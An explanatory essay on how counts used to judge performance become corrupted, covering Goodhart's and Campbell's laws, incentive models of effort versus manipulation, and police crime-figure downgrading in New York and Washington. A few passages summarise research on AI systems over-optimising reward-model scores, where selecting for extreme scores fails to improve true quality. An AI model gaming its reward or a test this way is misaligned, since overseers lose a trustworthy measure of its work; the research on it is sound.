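# How counts used to measure performance become corrupted

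## What a count measures and what it means for it to be corrupted

Organisations judge much of their work by counting. Police forces count the crimes they record, schools count the pupils who pass, and software laboratories count the tasks their systems complete. Such a count can change while the thing it is meant to measure stays the same, and this is more likely when somebody gains from the change. V. F. Ridgway described an early case in 1956, in which a public employment agency judged its interviewers by the number of interviews they held. According to a summary by the accounting professor Martin, the interviewers rushed through them, and very few applicants found jobs. The interviews did take place, but their number was a poor guide to how many people the agency was helping into work.

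A count is the number someone gets by adding up the events that qualify under a counting rule. The counting rule defines which events qualify, which heading each belongs under, and who decides. The underlying quantity is what users of the count hope to learn from it, such as the amount of robbery in a city. Often nobody can observe that quantity directly, which is why *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* defines an indicator as a set of statistics that stands in for it.

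Some real events never enter the count. The share that does is the recording rate. A count may also contain false entries, items that do not correspond to a real event of the kind counted. Write C for the count, N for the number of real events, r for the recording rate and F for the number of false entries. Then

C = rN + F

Suppose a city has 1,000 robberies in each of two years. The police make no false entries, but they record 90% of robberies in the first year and 80% in the second. The count falls from 900 to 800, or 11%, even though the number of robberies is the same. A flat count can be just as misleading. If robberies instead rise to 1,125 in the second year, the police record 900 in both years, and the count does not show the 12.5% increase.

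A low recording rate does not distort a trend if the rate is steady. If the police record half of all robberies every year and invent none, the count moves in proportion to the actual number of robberies. Changes in the rate do distort the trend, and a change of the same size has a larger effect when the rate is low. A drop from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the count by 11%, while a drop from 0.3 to 0.2 reduces it by a third. Someone who sees only C cannot work out N, because the recording rate and the number of false entries are also unknown. Misfiling distorts two counts at once, since an officer who enters a robbery as a theft lowers the recording rate for robbery and adds a false entry to the theft count.

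Many published figures are rates, meaning a count divided by a number of cases, the denominator. People can change a rate by choosing which cases to include. The historian Jerry Z. Muller, writing on the LSE blog, describes surgeons who improve their published results by refusing patients with complex problems. In an invented example, a surgeon operates on 100 patients and six die, a death rate of 6%. If he had turned away the ten hardest cases, three of whom died, his rate would have been three in 90, or 3.3%, with every record accurate and his surgery no better.

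The identity describes only the gap between a count and the events counted. As the surgeon and the employment agency show, those events can also diverge from the underlying quantity, even when the recording rate is 1 and there are no false entries.

### Corruption and its neighbours

A count is corrupted when it differs from the quantity it is meant to measure because the person or organisation being measured gains or loses when the count changes. This can happen without fraud or bad faith. *Perversity in public service performance measurement* (2005) discusses why measurement in public services can have dysfunctional consequences even when everyone involved means well. Several other faults look the same to an outside observer but have different causes.

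The simplest errors in a count are random. A tired clerk enters some robberies twice and leaves others out, and over many cases the mistakes roughly cancel. They stop cancelling if people fix only the mistakes that push the count in one direction. Suppose a station's books contain 20 duplicate entries and omit 20 real robberies, so the total is right. A commander who wants a low figure tells his staff to look for duplicates, and they remove 15, but nobody looks for the omissions. Each correction is accurate, yet the count is now 15 too low. The commander corrupted it by choosing which errors to fix according to the result he wanted.

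Records also change because new facts emerge. A man reports that a stranger robbed him of his phone, finds it under his car seat the next day and tells the police, who cancel the entry. The count falls and is closer to the truth. Bag-snatchings are harder to judge, because the difference between robbery and theft depends on whether the thief used force, and victims are often unsure. Either heading may be defensible in any one case. But if an officer chooses theft every time, and would have divided the cases more evenly had nobody been watching the robbery figures, then the stakes attached to those figures have made the robbery count lower than it would have been. The pattern across a batch of files might prove this, though no single file would.

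A new definition breaks a series without corrupting it, provided that users know about the change. When a legislature raises the value above which a theft is serious, the count of serious thefts falls overnight, and careful readers stop comparing the years before the change with those after it. But the body that writes the definition may also gain from the result. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account, the economist Charles Goodhart observes that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may overlook manipulation by those they regulate in order to claim success. A health ministry might, for example, redefine "waiting for treatment" a month before its deadline for shorter waits, announcing the change openly and giving respectable clinical reasons for it. Whether this is corruption depends on whether the ministry would have made the change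 without the deadline, which outsiders may never find out. But they can apply both definitions to the same year's patients and see how much of the improvement came from the new wording.

Finally, an indicator can be poor even when nobody is trying to move it. A scientific journal's impact factor is, roughly, its citations divided by the articles it publishes, so one heavily cited article can distort it. According to a Washington State University laboratory blog, the impact factor of *Acta Crystallographica Section A* rose from 2.051 in 2008 to 49.926 in 2009, above those of *Nature* and *Science*. A single article about a family of crystallography programs had drawn more than 6,600 citations, while the journal's second most cited article had 28. This case is close to corruption because the article invited users of the programs to cite it. The blog's writer calls the episode "somewhat honest",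 and the invitation reads more like a request for credit than a plan to raise the journal's impact factor. The writer also says an editor asked him to add at least five references to the editor's own journal before publication. That request is corruption in the full sense, and the resulting citations would be indistinguishable from any others.

### Early statements of the problem

Doubts about using counts to measure public services predate any theory of how people react to being measured. In 1938 Clarence Ridley, who directed the American city managers' association, and his assistant Herbert Simon published *Measuring Municipal Activities*. According to *Holding accountability to account*, they concluded that quantitative performance measures were mostly unsuited to such services because objectives were hard to define, most services had several purposes that someone would have to weigh against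 each other, and a difference between two cities might reflect local conditions as much as effort. These objections concern poor indicators and would hold even if no official cared about the figures.

Ridgway's article, *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, examines how people behave under a single measure, several measures and a composite. In a passage quoted in Ness Labs' *The fallacy of "what gets measured gets managed"*, he calls quantitative measures "undoubtedly useful" and blames the harm on indiscriminate use by people who know too little about the side effects. Under a single measure, investigators with a quota of eight cases a month picked quick ones near the end of the month and left harder, more urgent ones waiting, and production managers trying to set monthly records neglected maintenance. The management writer Peter Drucker had recommended using several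 measures at once, but Ridgway objected that this leaves each manager to guess whether a gain on one is worth a loss on another. A composite, which weights the measures and combines them into one score, fixes these trade-offs in advance, but one used in the US Air Force still brought tension, lower morale and antagonism between crews.

All this rests on a collection of cases, and Ridgway ended by asking for more research. According to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, later writers most often quote his point that staff are likely to read even a measure introduced purely for information as a definition of what matters in their job. If so, a manager can create stakes without offering anyone a reward.

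Goodhart came to the subject from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each country tended to choose the measure of money that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income in cash terms. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 could account for some of that, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the central banks had chosen. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year he remarked that any regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) quotes a stronger version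 from his 1984 book, in which the regularity "will collapse".

The money supply figure can become corrupted without anyone misreporting it. In 1971, the British authorities lifted direct controls on bank lending, partly because the past relationship between money, incomes and interest rates looked stable. Banks then competed so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing it again. Such deposits increase the money supply without financing any purchases, so the figure was accurate but no longer tracked what it was supposed to.

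Goodhart's law therefore covers more than corruption. In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) imagines policymakers who notice that wedding ring sales predict births and restrict those sales to slow population growth. Couples marry without rings, or have children without marrying, and the correlation fails even though nobody has tried to influence a statistic. Steele compares the law with the critique by the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that a relationship observed under one policy cannot predict results under another if people's responses to the first policy helped to produce it. Lucas's solution was to build people's likely reactions into the forecasting model, a remedy that Goodhart's remark does not include.

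In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, the psychologist Donald Campbell (1976) offered two "pessimistic laws", which later writers usually combine into one. The first is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". The second is that such an indicator also becomes more apt to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell had presented a version of the paper at a conference in Hungary in May 1974, which supports the claim in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) that he arguably has precedence over Goodhart.

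Either fault can occur without the other. In the robbery example, the indicator becomes inaccurate while conditions on the streets stay the same. The reverse happened in Campbell's example of Soviet factories. A nail factory made its largest nails when planners judged output by weight, and its smallest when they judged it by the number of items. Even if the reported tonnage was correct, customers went without the nails they needed. Campbell thought police clearance figures and school tests had both faults. The distinction matters for remedies because a perfect audit would correct the records but wouldn't change the work they measure.

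Campbell described his evidence as "predominantly anecdotal". He proposed his laws for the United States at least, and took the Soviet literature on production goals as a sign that the problem may be universal. His best comparison was between Chicago's voting returns and its census figures. The vote had elaborate precautions and the census had few, yet people trusted the census more, and Campbell believed they were right to. Votes had always decided jobs, money and power, whereas until recently hardly any political decision had depended on the census. One city proves little, but the comparison suggests that high stakes can corrupt a count even when it is well protected.

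The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her paper *'Improving ratings'* (1997) examined the spread of audit through British universities and restated Goodhart's law in general terms: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre (2000) notes that she was following Keith Hoskin. Her next sentence, which Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* quotes, makes the narrower claim that the more people come to expect good examination results, the less well the results distinguish between candidates. That could happen through honest learning, if every candidate did well, and it would then spoil a ranking without corrupting anything. The famous sentence also lacks Campbell's "the more", so it leaves out the possibility that a measure might lose a little of its value under light pressure and most of it under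 heavy pressure. Manheim and Garrabrant observe that writers have stretched the term "Goodhart's law", perhaps so far that its meaning is ambiguous.

### Why organisations count anyway

A private firm can look at its profits, but a public agency has no equivalent. Behn (2003) points out in *Why Measure Performance?* that the financial ratios of business do not suit public agencies, so their managers have to find something else, and a count is the obvious candidate. With counts, a manager who cannot watch the work can compare 50 offices on one sheet of paper, and a voter who will never read a case file can ask why this year is worse than last. Strathern traced the appeal of counts in education to a 1792 proposal to mark all examination answers numerically, so that examiners could declare one candidate the best. People could also inspect the written marks afterwards, and once they could measure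 attainment, they could set targets for it.

Muller, in Project Syndicate's *The Metric God That Failed*, writes that the management writer Tom Peters popularised the dictum "What gets measured gets done" in 1986. Ness Labs suggests that the related slogan "What gets measured gets managed" probably goes back to Ridgway's article, even though that article was a warning about measurement. Managers give many reasons for measuring performance, including learning and openness to the public, but *Perversity in public service performance measurement* finds that control is the dominant one in public services.

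People also tend to choose counts that have worked well in the past. The central banks of the 1970s picked the measures of money that had been most reliable, and Campbell remarked that the Soviet output figures had been useful summaries of factory productivity before planners made them goals. In both cases, the evidence for relying on the figures came from a period when nobody had much reason to influence them.

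## Why rewarding a count separates it from reality

Someone who gains from a higher count can raise it by doing more of the work it is meant to measure or by finding an easier way to add to it. A simple model, of the kind economists use to study pay, shows how people divide their effort between the two as more depends on the count.

### Effort and manipulation

Call the person or office under measurement the agent. The agent chooses an amount of real effort, e, and an amount of manipulation, m, meaning anything that adds to the count without adding to the real work. Each unit of effort produces k units of real output, so

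count = ke + m

Here m corresponds to the false entries F in the earlier identity. When the agent wants a low count, as a police force may with robberies, m stands for the real events it leaves out, and the reasoning is much the same.

The agent gains b for each unit of the count, so b measures the stakes. Effort is tiring and manipulation is risky, and each gets harder the more of it the agent has already done. The model therefore sets the cost of effort at e²/2 and the cost of manipulation at cm²/2. The number c is high if checks are frequent, penalties are heavy or the agent's conscience is strong. The agent's payoff is

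b(ke + m) − e²/2 − cm²/2

An agent who wants the largest payoff adds effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. That unit brings in bk and costs e, so e = bk. One more unit of manipulation brings in b and costs cm, so m = b/c. Higher stakes raise both. Real output, ke, comes to bk², and the false share of the count is

m / (ke + m) = 1 / (1 + ck²)

The false share of the count does not depend on the stakes, b. If b doubles, real output and manipulation both double, so the share stays the same. It falls only if manipulation becomes harder or effort becomes more productive. With k = 1 and c = 4, a fifth of the count is false.

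Now suppose that the agent cannot put in more than 10 units of effort, perhaps because the staff are already working every available hour.

| Stakes (b) | Limit on effort | Real output | Manipulation | Count | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 20% |
| 40 | none | 40 | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% |

At stakes of 10, the agent has just reached the limit of real improvement. Raising the stakes to 40 lifts the count by 60%, from 12.5 to 20, and all of the increase comes from manipulation. A manager who saw only the count would think the extra pressure had worked. Pressure does the most damage where real improvement is out of reach, because the agent can then raise the count only by manipulating it.

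The false share can rise even without a hard limit. It stays constant in the basic model only because the costs of effort and manipulation rise at the same pace. If effort costs e³/3 instead, each further improvement is much harder than the last, and the agent chooses e = √b (with k still at 1). The false share is then 44% at stakes of 10 and 61% at stakes of 40, even though real output doubles between the two. An office that has already made the easy improvements is in roughly this position.

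### Work that the count leaves out

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled agents with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. One of their examples was the American argument over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and drill the basic skills in the tests. In the main version of the model, the agent's costs depend only on the total attention he gives his tasks, so a larger reward for one task draws attention away from the others.

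Suppose a teacher on a fixed wage spends ten hours a week on arithmetic, which the state tests, and ten on writing, which it does not. She is then offered a bonus for arithmetic scores, so she moves five hours from writing to arithmetic. The scores rise, every mark is accurate, and the pupils are better at arithmetic. But they now get half as much teaching in writing, and checking the arithmetic papers would not reveal this.

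Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when the employer has a good objective measure of output and the employee responds strongly to pay. The harder it is to measure the other tasks that compete for the employee's time, the weaker the reward for the measurable task should be. This advice makes sense only if people on a fixed wage still do a reasonable amount of work. In a survey of research on incentives, Prendergast (1999) reports that recent empirical work had found people reallocating effort in response to incentive contracts. He adds that the theory predicts complex jobs will typically have no explicit performance pay.

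An employer can also redesign the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it should give the most easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and tie the first worker's pay more closely to results. A school might pay one teacher a bonus for results in basic skills and another a fixed wage to teach everything else. Where the employer cannot separate the tasks, it can restrict the activities that compete with them. This is one reason a firm might forbid a bureaucrat on a fixed wage from doing private business during office hours but allow a salesman on commission to do it.

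A count can also misdirect effort within a single task if it responds to the wrong actions. Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) studied contracts that reward an agent for something other than the employer's real objective. It found that these contracts generally give imperfect incentives, even when the agent does not mind risk, and that the size of the loss depends on how the measure is related to the objective. As Holmstrom and Milgrom describe Baker's model, the agent distributes his effort badly across the situations he meets.

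Suppose a health inspector's employer counts inspections. In a small shop, each unit of her effort yields three inspections and one unit of public safety. In a restaurant, it yields one inspection and three units of safety. Effort e in each kind of place costs her e²/2, as before. If she gains b per inspection, she puts 3b of effort into shops and b into restaurants, which produces 6b units of safety. If she gained b per unit of safety, she would put b into shops and 3b into restaurants, which would produce 10b. She works equally hard in both cases, and every inspection takes place, but rewarding inspections produces 40% less safety than rewarding safety would.

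In *Performance Measurement in Military Operations*, Blanken and Lepore (2012) adapt Baker's model to armies and distinguish the information a measure gives leaders from the incentives it gives commanders. A measure can provide good information without good incentives, or the reverse. In their example, the enemy is either weak or strong. A direct attack is right against a weak enemy and is worth 20 to the political leaders, while an indirect attack is right against a strong enemy and is worth 5. The leaders will end the war only when they are certain that the value has reached 10, but they can see neither the enemy's strength nor the commander's choice. If they score the commander 1 for the right attack and 0 for the wrong one, he always chooses correctly, so the score is always 1 and the leaders cannot tell whether they have won. Suppose they instead give him 2 for a direct attack on a strong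 enemy, 1 for any indirect attack and 0 for a direct attack on a weak enemy. A commander who wants a high score now always chooses the wrong attack, but leaders who understand his motives can work out the enemy's strength exactly from his score.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which a measure and a goal come apart when someone pushes hard on the measure.

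In the regressional variant, choosing the highest scorers also means choosing those whose scores were raised by error. The police district that closed the most cases this year was probably lucky as well as good, so its figure likely overstates its real performance. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team on height alone. The paper treats this variant as the easiest to overcome, since someone who knows how noisy a measure is can mark down the top scores in advance.

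In the extremal variant, the measure reaches values at which its relationship with the goal no longer holds. The number of patients a doctor sees in a day may be a fair guide to the care she provides when it is between 15 and 30, but a very poor one when it is 90.

The causal variant arises when the people in charge change the measure's value in a way that does not advance the goal. A library that halves its loan period will record more renewals, and so more loans, without anybody reading more.

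In the adversarial variant, other people with their own aims respond to the measure. For example, officers whose commander rewards a low robbery count record robberies as thefts.

The variants often occur together, but only the adversarial one requires somebody else to react to the measure. Regressional and extremal failures can arise just from using an honest count to choose, so a high score that later proves misleading is weak evidence of manipulation. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of research on testing AI systems, similarly treats the four variants as possible explanations, each of which needs evidence of its own mechanism.

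### How large the errors can get

Choosing the highest scorers does much more damage when a few of the errors are very large. Suppose 1,000 offices each close between 80 and 120 cases a year. If their clerks miscount by no more than five, the office with the highest figure is among the best. But suppose clerks in three random offices type an extra zero at the end of the total. Those offices go to the top of the list with figures of around 1,000, though on average they are no better than the rest. If head office rewards the top 200, it still picks mostly good offices, but if it rewards only the top three, it picks only the offices with typing errors.

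A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value beyond x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows, so enormous values are rare but not negligible. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution (the bell curve), they are so rare that they hardly matter.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is an error usually independent of it, and study what happens to G among the top scorers as selection gets stricter. If the goal and the error both follow normal curves, the correlation between M and G among those selected falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows a heavy-tailed power law, stricter selection first raises G among those selected and then lowers it, until the top scorers are no better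 than a random choice.

They also estimate how strictly to select when the measure's errors are heavy-tailed. Even with a correlation of 0.9 between the measure and the goal, choosing fewer than about the top half can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is around 14%, and choosing the top 1% safely requires 0.99995. These figures are rules of thumb for unfavourable conditions. If the goal itself has a heavy tail, selection can be much stricter before it becomes counterproductive, and if the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, the measure becomes an excellent guide at the extreme.

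In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) reach a similar result for AI systems trained to earn high scores from a reward model, a program that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. If the errors in the scores are heavy-tailed enough, selecting for extreme scores does not improve true quality, but quality can keep rising if the errors are light-tailed enough and independent of it. Scores from the two publicly available reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They think the errors are probably not independent of quality in practice.

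The assumption that the error is independent of the goal is especially doubtful for a count under pressure. Offices that cannot improve may have the most reason to manipulate the count, so the worst performers may have the largest errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which the error averages zero at every level of the goal but has its heaviest tail where the goal is worst. As selection gets stricter, the expected value of the goal falls without limit. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) also allow the error to depend on the goal. They find that when both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising even as its correlation with the measure disappears. They call this the benign form of the law. In another of their examples, large errors go with low values of the goal, and the goal collapses faster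 when the error has a lighter tail. Predicting the effect of selection therefore requires knowing which performers make the large errors as well as how heavy the error's tail is.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can tell in advance at what point further optimisation of a general-purpose AI system will become harmful, because nobody can describe precisely enough how its objective differs from what its developers intended. An organisation that counts closed cases is better placed, because it can reopen a random sample of files from the top-ranked offices and see what sort of errors put them there.

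### Counts that pass through a hierarchy

Most counts pass through several people before they reach the person who acts on them. Suppose 100 operations fail in a month, and the reports go up through five levels of command. At each level, an officer leaves out a tenth of the failures reported to him, perhaps the ones that seem doubtful. The top commander hears of 59, although no officer has left out more than ten and each could defend his omissions.

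Such a bias can arise without any intention to mislead. Golman and Bhatia (2012), in *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression*, model a manager who has only unreliable signs of how well an employee has worked. The manager tries to be accurate but feels worse about rating someone too low than too high, so his ratings come out too high. This result requires both the uncertainty and the uneven regret. The model concerns ratings of subordinates, but an officer who fears reporting a false failure more than missing a real one would probably also make his reports too favorable.

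Demands can grow as they pass down a hierarchy. If a minister asks for a count of 20 and managers at three successive levels each add 10% to be safe, the front line has to deliver nearly 27. If it can really produce no more than 10, it has to report nearly 17 false units to comply, ten because of the minister's demand and almost seven because of the managers' additions.

Supervision may also weaken. A supervisor whose promotion depends on the same count as her staff's pay has little reason to check how they reached it, and this lowers c, their cost of manipulation. In the model, with stakes held at 10, a fall in c from 4 to 1 raises manipulation from 2.5 to 10 and the false share from 20% to 50%, which is as bad as the fourfold rise in stakes in the table.

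Leaders may not know how far this has gone. Blanken and Lepore compare a commander who shares the leaders' aims with one who only maximises the metric. Their model implies that if the commander only maximises the metric and the leaders are unsure whether he does, the leaders will overestimate how close they are to their goal.

Managers can also mistake the measure for the goal, which the accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler call surrogation. A hospital manager who wants patients to understand their treatment better might count the leaflets handed out as a rough guide, and a year later sincerely believe that handing out leaflets is the same as informing patients. In experiments, Choi and his colleagues found that rewards made this confusion worse, though less so when people's pay depended on several measures instead of one.

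Surrogation removes two deterrents to manipulation that the model assumes, guilt and the fear of discovery. A manager who thinks the leaflets are the goal sees no reason to hide cupboards full of them from an auditor. Abolishing his bonus might not help much, if Ridgway was right that staff can respond to a measure even when no reward is attached to it.

### When rewarding a count helps

Strathern's sentence about measures and targets is too strong if it means that every target fails. In the model without a limit on effort, doubling the stakes doubles real output. The count also remains a usable guide to that output because it is always too high by the same 25%. It would still mislead someone comparing two offices if the count were easier to manipulate in one than in the other.

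The model also gives a rough answer to how large the stakes should be. Suppose each real unit is worth v to the organisation, and the organisation ultimately bears the agent's costs, because it has to offer a salary that makes the job worth taking. The net benefit is vke − e²/2 − cm²/2. Substituting e = bk and m = b/c and choosing the best b gives

b = v × ck² / (1 + ck²)

This is v multiplied by the true share of the count, or 0.8v in the example. So even a count that people manipulate is worth rewarding, though at less than the full value of the output. If the agent's effort has a limit, the stakes should never exceed the level at which the agent reaches it.

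False entries may do further harm, such as by sending money to the wrong district. If each one does harm worth h, the best stakes are lower, and they fall to zero when h reaches ck²v. With k = 1 and c = 4, offering no reward becomes the best policy once a false entry does four times as much harm as a real unit does good. If checks are so weak that c is only 0.5, that threshold drops to half the good a real unit does.

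Rewarding a count suits the job of a factory worker who makes identical bolts under regular inspection. She can make more bolts, an inspector rejects the bad ones, and she has little other valuable work to neglect, provided somebody else maintains the machine. It suits a detective's job much less well, because solving a case depends partly on luck and witnesses, he often decides how to record the result, and much of his useful work is never counted.

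Firms often seem to behave as the theory predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to research on franchising, which found that people who own their branch of a chain have strong performance incentives, while managers of identical company-owned branches receive no incentive pay. A franchisee who neglected the building to raise this month's sales would bear the loss himself. They also cite studies of electronics companies, which tend to employ their own sales staff instead of independent agents when some aspects of selling are hard to measure. This is weaker evidence that the rewards improve results, because the research covers what firms chose and does not compare outcomes with and without the reward.

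An organisation can also combine a count with a supervisor's judgement, which can cover work that the count misses. But workers have to trust their employer, who can break a promise to reward good work by denying that the work was good. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) shows that a more accurate objective measure can help, because it makes the continuing relationship more valuable to the firm. The firm then has more to lose by breaking its word and can sometimes give judgement more weight. Managers can also be too lenient, as Golman and Bhatia describe, which is a reason not to rely on judgement alone.

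Many public bodies reward people with promotion more than pay, and the advice to weaken rewards as a measure becomes more distorted may not apply there. *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* analyses employees who care about their future careers and face ratchet effects, in which a good result this year brings a harder target next year. Under those conditions, a more distorted measure can sometimes justify stronger financial incentives, and bureaucratic promotion rules may be the best available arrangement.

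## Leaving crimes out of the count or recording them as something lesser

Police forces usually want low crime figures, so they corrupt them mostly by leaving offences out. An officer can do this by not recording an offence, or by recording it under a heading that the force does not publish.

The recording rate for a crime, r, depends on victims as well as the police. If victims report a share p of offences, and the police correctly record a share q of those reports, then r = pq. For example, if victims report half of a city's 1,000 robberies and the police record 80% of those reports as robberies, the count is 400. Officers lower q when they talk a victim out of making a complaint, record several offences as one or record a lesser offence. They may eventually lower p too, since people whose complaints led to nothing have less reason to make another. An unrecorded crime benefits a force in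 two ways, because it is missing from both the crime count and the list of unsolved crimes.

Moving offences between headings leaves more evidence than failing to record them. Suppose a city publishes its count of armed assaults but not its count of a lesser firearms offence, and in one year the police record 200 of the first and 50 of the second. The next year the same number of each crime occurs, but the police record 40 of the armed assaults as the lesser offence. The public sees armed assaults fall by 20%, to 160. Anyone with access to both counts would see that the lesser offence rose to 90 and the total stayed at 250. This would be a good reason to read the case files, but it wouldn't prove misconduct, because a real change in the mix of crimes could produce the same figures.

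### How a police report becomes a statistic

*The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (D.C. Office of the Inspector General, 2026) describes how police in Washington record crimes. The officer who attends an incident describes it in a report and classifies the offence. A sergeant or lieutenant reviews the report and can send it back for correction. Watch commanders or specialist detectives also review certain offences, such as homicides and sexual assaults. Once a supervisor approves the report, its data go into the department's daily totals and onto its public website.

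The department counts each incident once, under its most serious offence, so the choice of that offence determines whether and where the incident appears in the public figures. The FBI's national system instead counts victims, accepts up to ten offences per incident and includes reports from other agencies in the city. An assault with pepper spray may be a simple assault under the D.C. Code, but the FBI counts it as an aggravated assault. For 2025, the department's website showed 126 homicides and the FBI's system showed 116. The inspectors regard each figure as correct under the rules of its own system.

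Authorised users could change the offence classification in an approved report without a second approval, and the software did not notify the supervisor or the officer who wrote the report. The department could legitimately use this feature to correct entries for the FBI. The software logged every edit, but no unit routinely read the log.

Until about 2013, a Staff Review Unit outside the patrol chain of command checked each classification against the written account and could reject reports where the two did not match. The department closed the unit while changing its records system and never replaced it. District commanders and their supervisors, who also had to answer for the crime figures, then became responsible for catching errors. In the model of effort and manipulation, closing the unit lowered c, the cost of manipulation.

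### CompStat and the New York surveys

New York's police department made commanders answerable for crime figures through CompStat, a management system it introduced in 1994. Using maps and recent counts, senior officers regularly questioned precinct commanders in front of their colleagues about where crime had risen and what they were doing about it. According to the D.C. inspectors, the system had four principles: accurate and timely information, rapid deployment, effective tactics, and follow-up that holds commanders accountable. The first and last conflict, because the precincts whose commanders are under scrutiny supply the information. Washington began adopting parts of the system in 2002.

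In 2008, John Eterno, a retired New York police captain, and the political scientist Eli Silverman sent anonymous questionnaires to 1,197 retired officers of the rank of captain and above, a survey they discuss in their book *The Crime Numbers Game* (2012). They received 491 replies, 323 of them from people who had served under CompStat. These officers reported much more pressure to reduce serious crime figures than those who had retired earlier. More than 100 of them knew of changes to crime reports that they considered unethical. Some described colleagues who searched eBay for a low price for a stolen item, because only thefts worth more than $1,000 were felonies that appeared in the headline figures.

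In 2012 the two researchers surveyed retired officers of every rank. Of the 4,069 people they emailed, 1,962 replied, including 871 who had retired since 2002. More than half of those 871 said they personally knew of manipulated crime reports, and over 80% of the officers who said so knew of at least three instances.

Only about 48% of the whole sample replied, but even if recent retirees replied at the same rate and none of those who ignored the email knew of any manipulation, about a quarter of recent retirees would still have known of some. The number of reports officers changed is harder to estimate, because 50 officers could truthfully say they knew of manipulation after hearing about the same altered robbery report. The replies also depended on memory, and retired officers may hold grudges. The police department objected that its own audits found few errors and that outside researchers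 had judged its figures reliable.

The criminologist Franklin Zimring, in *The City That Became Safe* (2012), compared the police figures with sources the police did not control, such as health department records of homicides and insurance claims for stolen cars, and confirmed that crime had fallen a great deal. This is compatible with what the retired officers described, because crime can fall substantially even while police downgrade some offenses. In 2013, a committee of former prosecutors appointed by the department reported that misclassification might have had an appreciable effect on some published crime rates.

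### Washington's commanders and two readings of their testimony

Washington's recorded crime rose sharply in 2023 and then fell. In August 2025 President Trump took temporary control of the city's police, claiming that violent crime was getting worse and that officials had manipulated the figures. Nearly everyone who then investigated the figures had a stake in the answer. Republicans in Congress were defending the takeover, Democrats were opposing it, and the mayor had her own record to protect.

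The department's daily public figures cover nine categories: homicide, sexual abuse, assault with a dangerous weapon, robbery, burglary, arson, motor vehicle theft, theft from vehicles and other theft. They leave out many offences that a resident would consider serious, including felony assault, which covers some significant injuries, and endangerment with a firearm, a recently created offence for recklessly firing a gun without hitting anyone.

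*Leadership Breakdown* (2025), by the House Oversight Committee's majority staff, includes extracts from interviews with the seven serving district commanders and one who was suspended. "Commander A" reported a shooting in which nobody was hit as an assault with a dangerous weapon. A superior told him it sounded like endangerment with a firearm. When the commander asked whether this was a question or an order, he learned that an executive assistant chief had decided on the lesser offence, which removed the shooting from the public figures. "Commander B" saw calls about burglaries turn into reports of unlawful entry and theft. In a typical report, a resident had come home to find the door open and the television gone. The commander said that the lesser offences were technically present but the proper charge was burglary.

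Chief Pamela Smith, who led the department from 2023 to 2025, required commanders to tell their superiors about offences in the published categories before anyone classified them. Commander A said no previous chief had done this. Earlier chiefs held one crime briefing a week, but under Smith commanders attended two in person and three by video. Commander E recalled having to explain 13 robberies in about a day and feeling personally accused of them: "I swear I did not commit them." Commander D said that officers feared being transferred if their numbers rose. This testimony suggests that the stakes were high, especially for the published offences, since Commander E said a rise in those upset the chief's staff more than a rise in others.

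Five days later the committee's Democratic staff used the same interviews to reach the opposite conclusion in *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025). They quoted Commander D as reporting no pressure to downgrade crimes and "Commander F" as denying even indirect pressure to use the new offences more often. Several commanders said they needed accurate data to decide where to send officers. Commander B pointed out that a commander who hid crimes would lose resources to other districts, which gives commanders an incentive to record them.

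The commanders also disagreed about what the new firearms offence had replaced. Commander A thought the department was using it inappropriately, in place of assault with a dangerous weapon. Commander D believed the police would previously have recorded most of these cases as unlawful discharge, a lesser offence. If D is right, the new offence took few cases out of the public count. The number of endangerment cases would rise either way, so counting them cannot settle the disagreement. An investigator would have to read a sample of the files and decide how the police would have classified each case before the law changed.

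Each staff chose its own extracts, and the Democrats complained that the majority had not released the full transcripts. WTOP's *Bowser slams 'politically motivated' House committee report on DC crime data* reports that Mayor Muriel Bowser made a similar objection in a letter. She counted 22 block quotations complaining about Smith's management, 20 of them from two officials, and noted that the committee had interviewed neither Smith nor her assistant chiefs. The two officials' detailed accounts may be accurate, especially about orders they received themselves, but they are not enough to establish how common such orders were across all seven districts.

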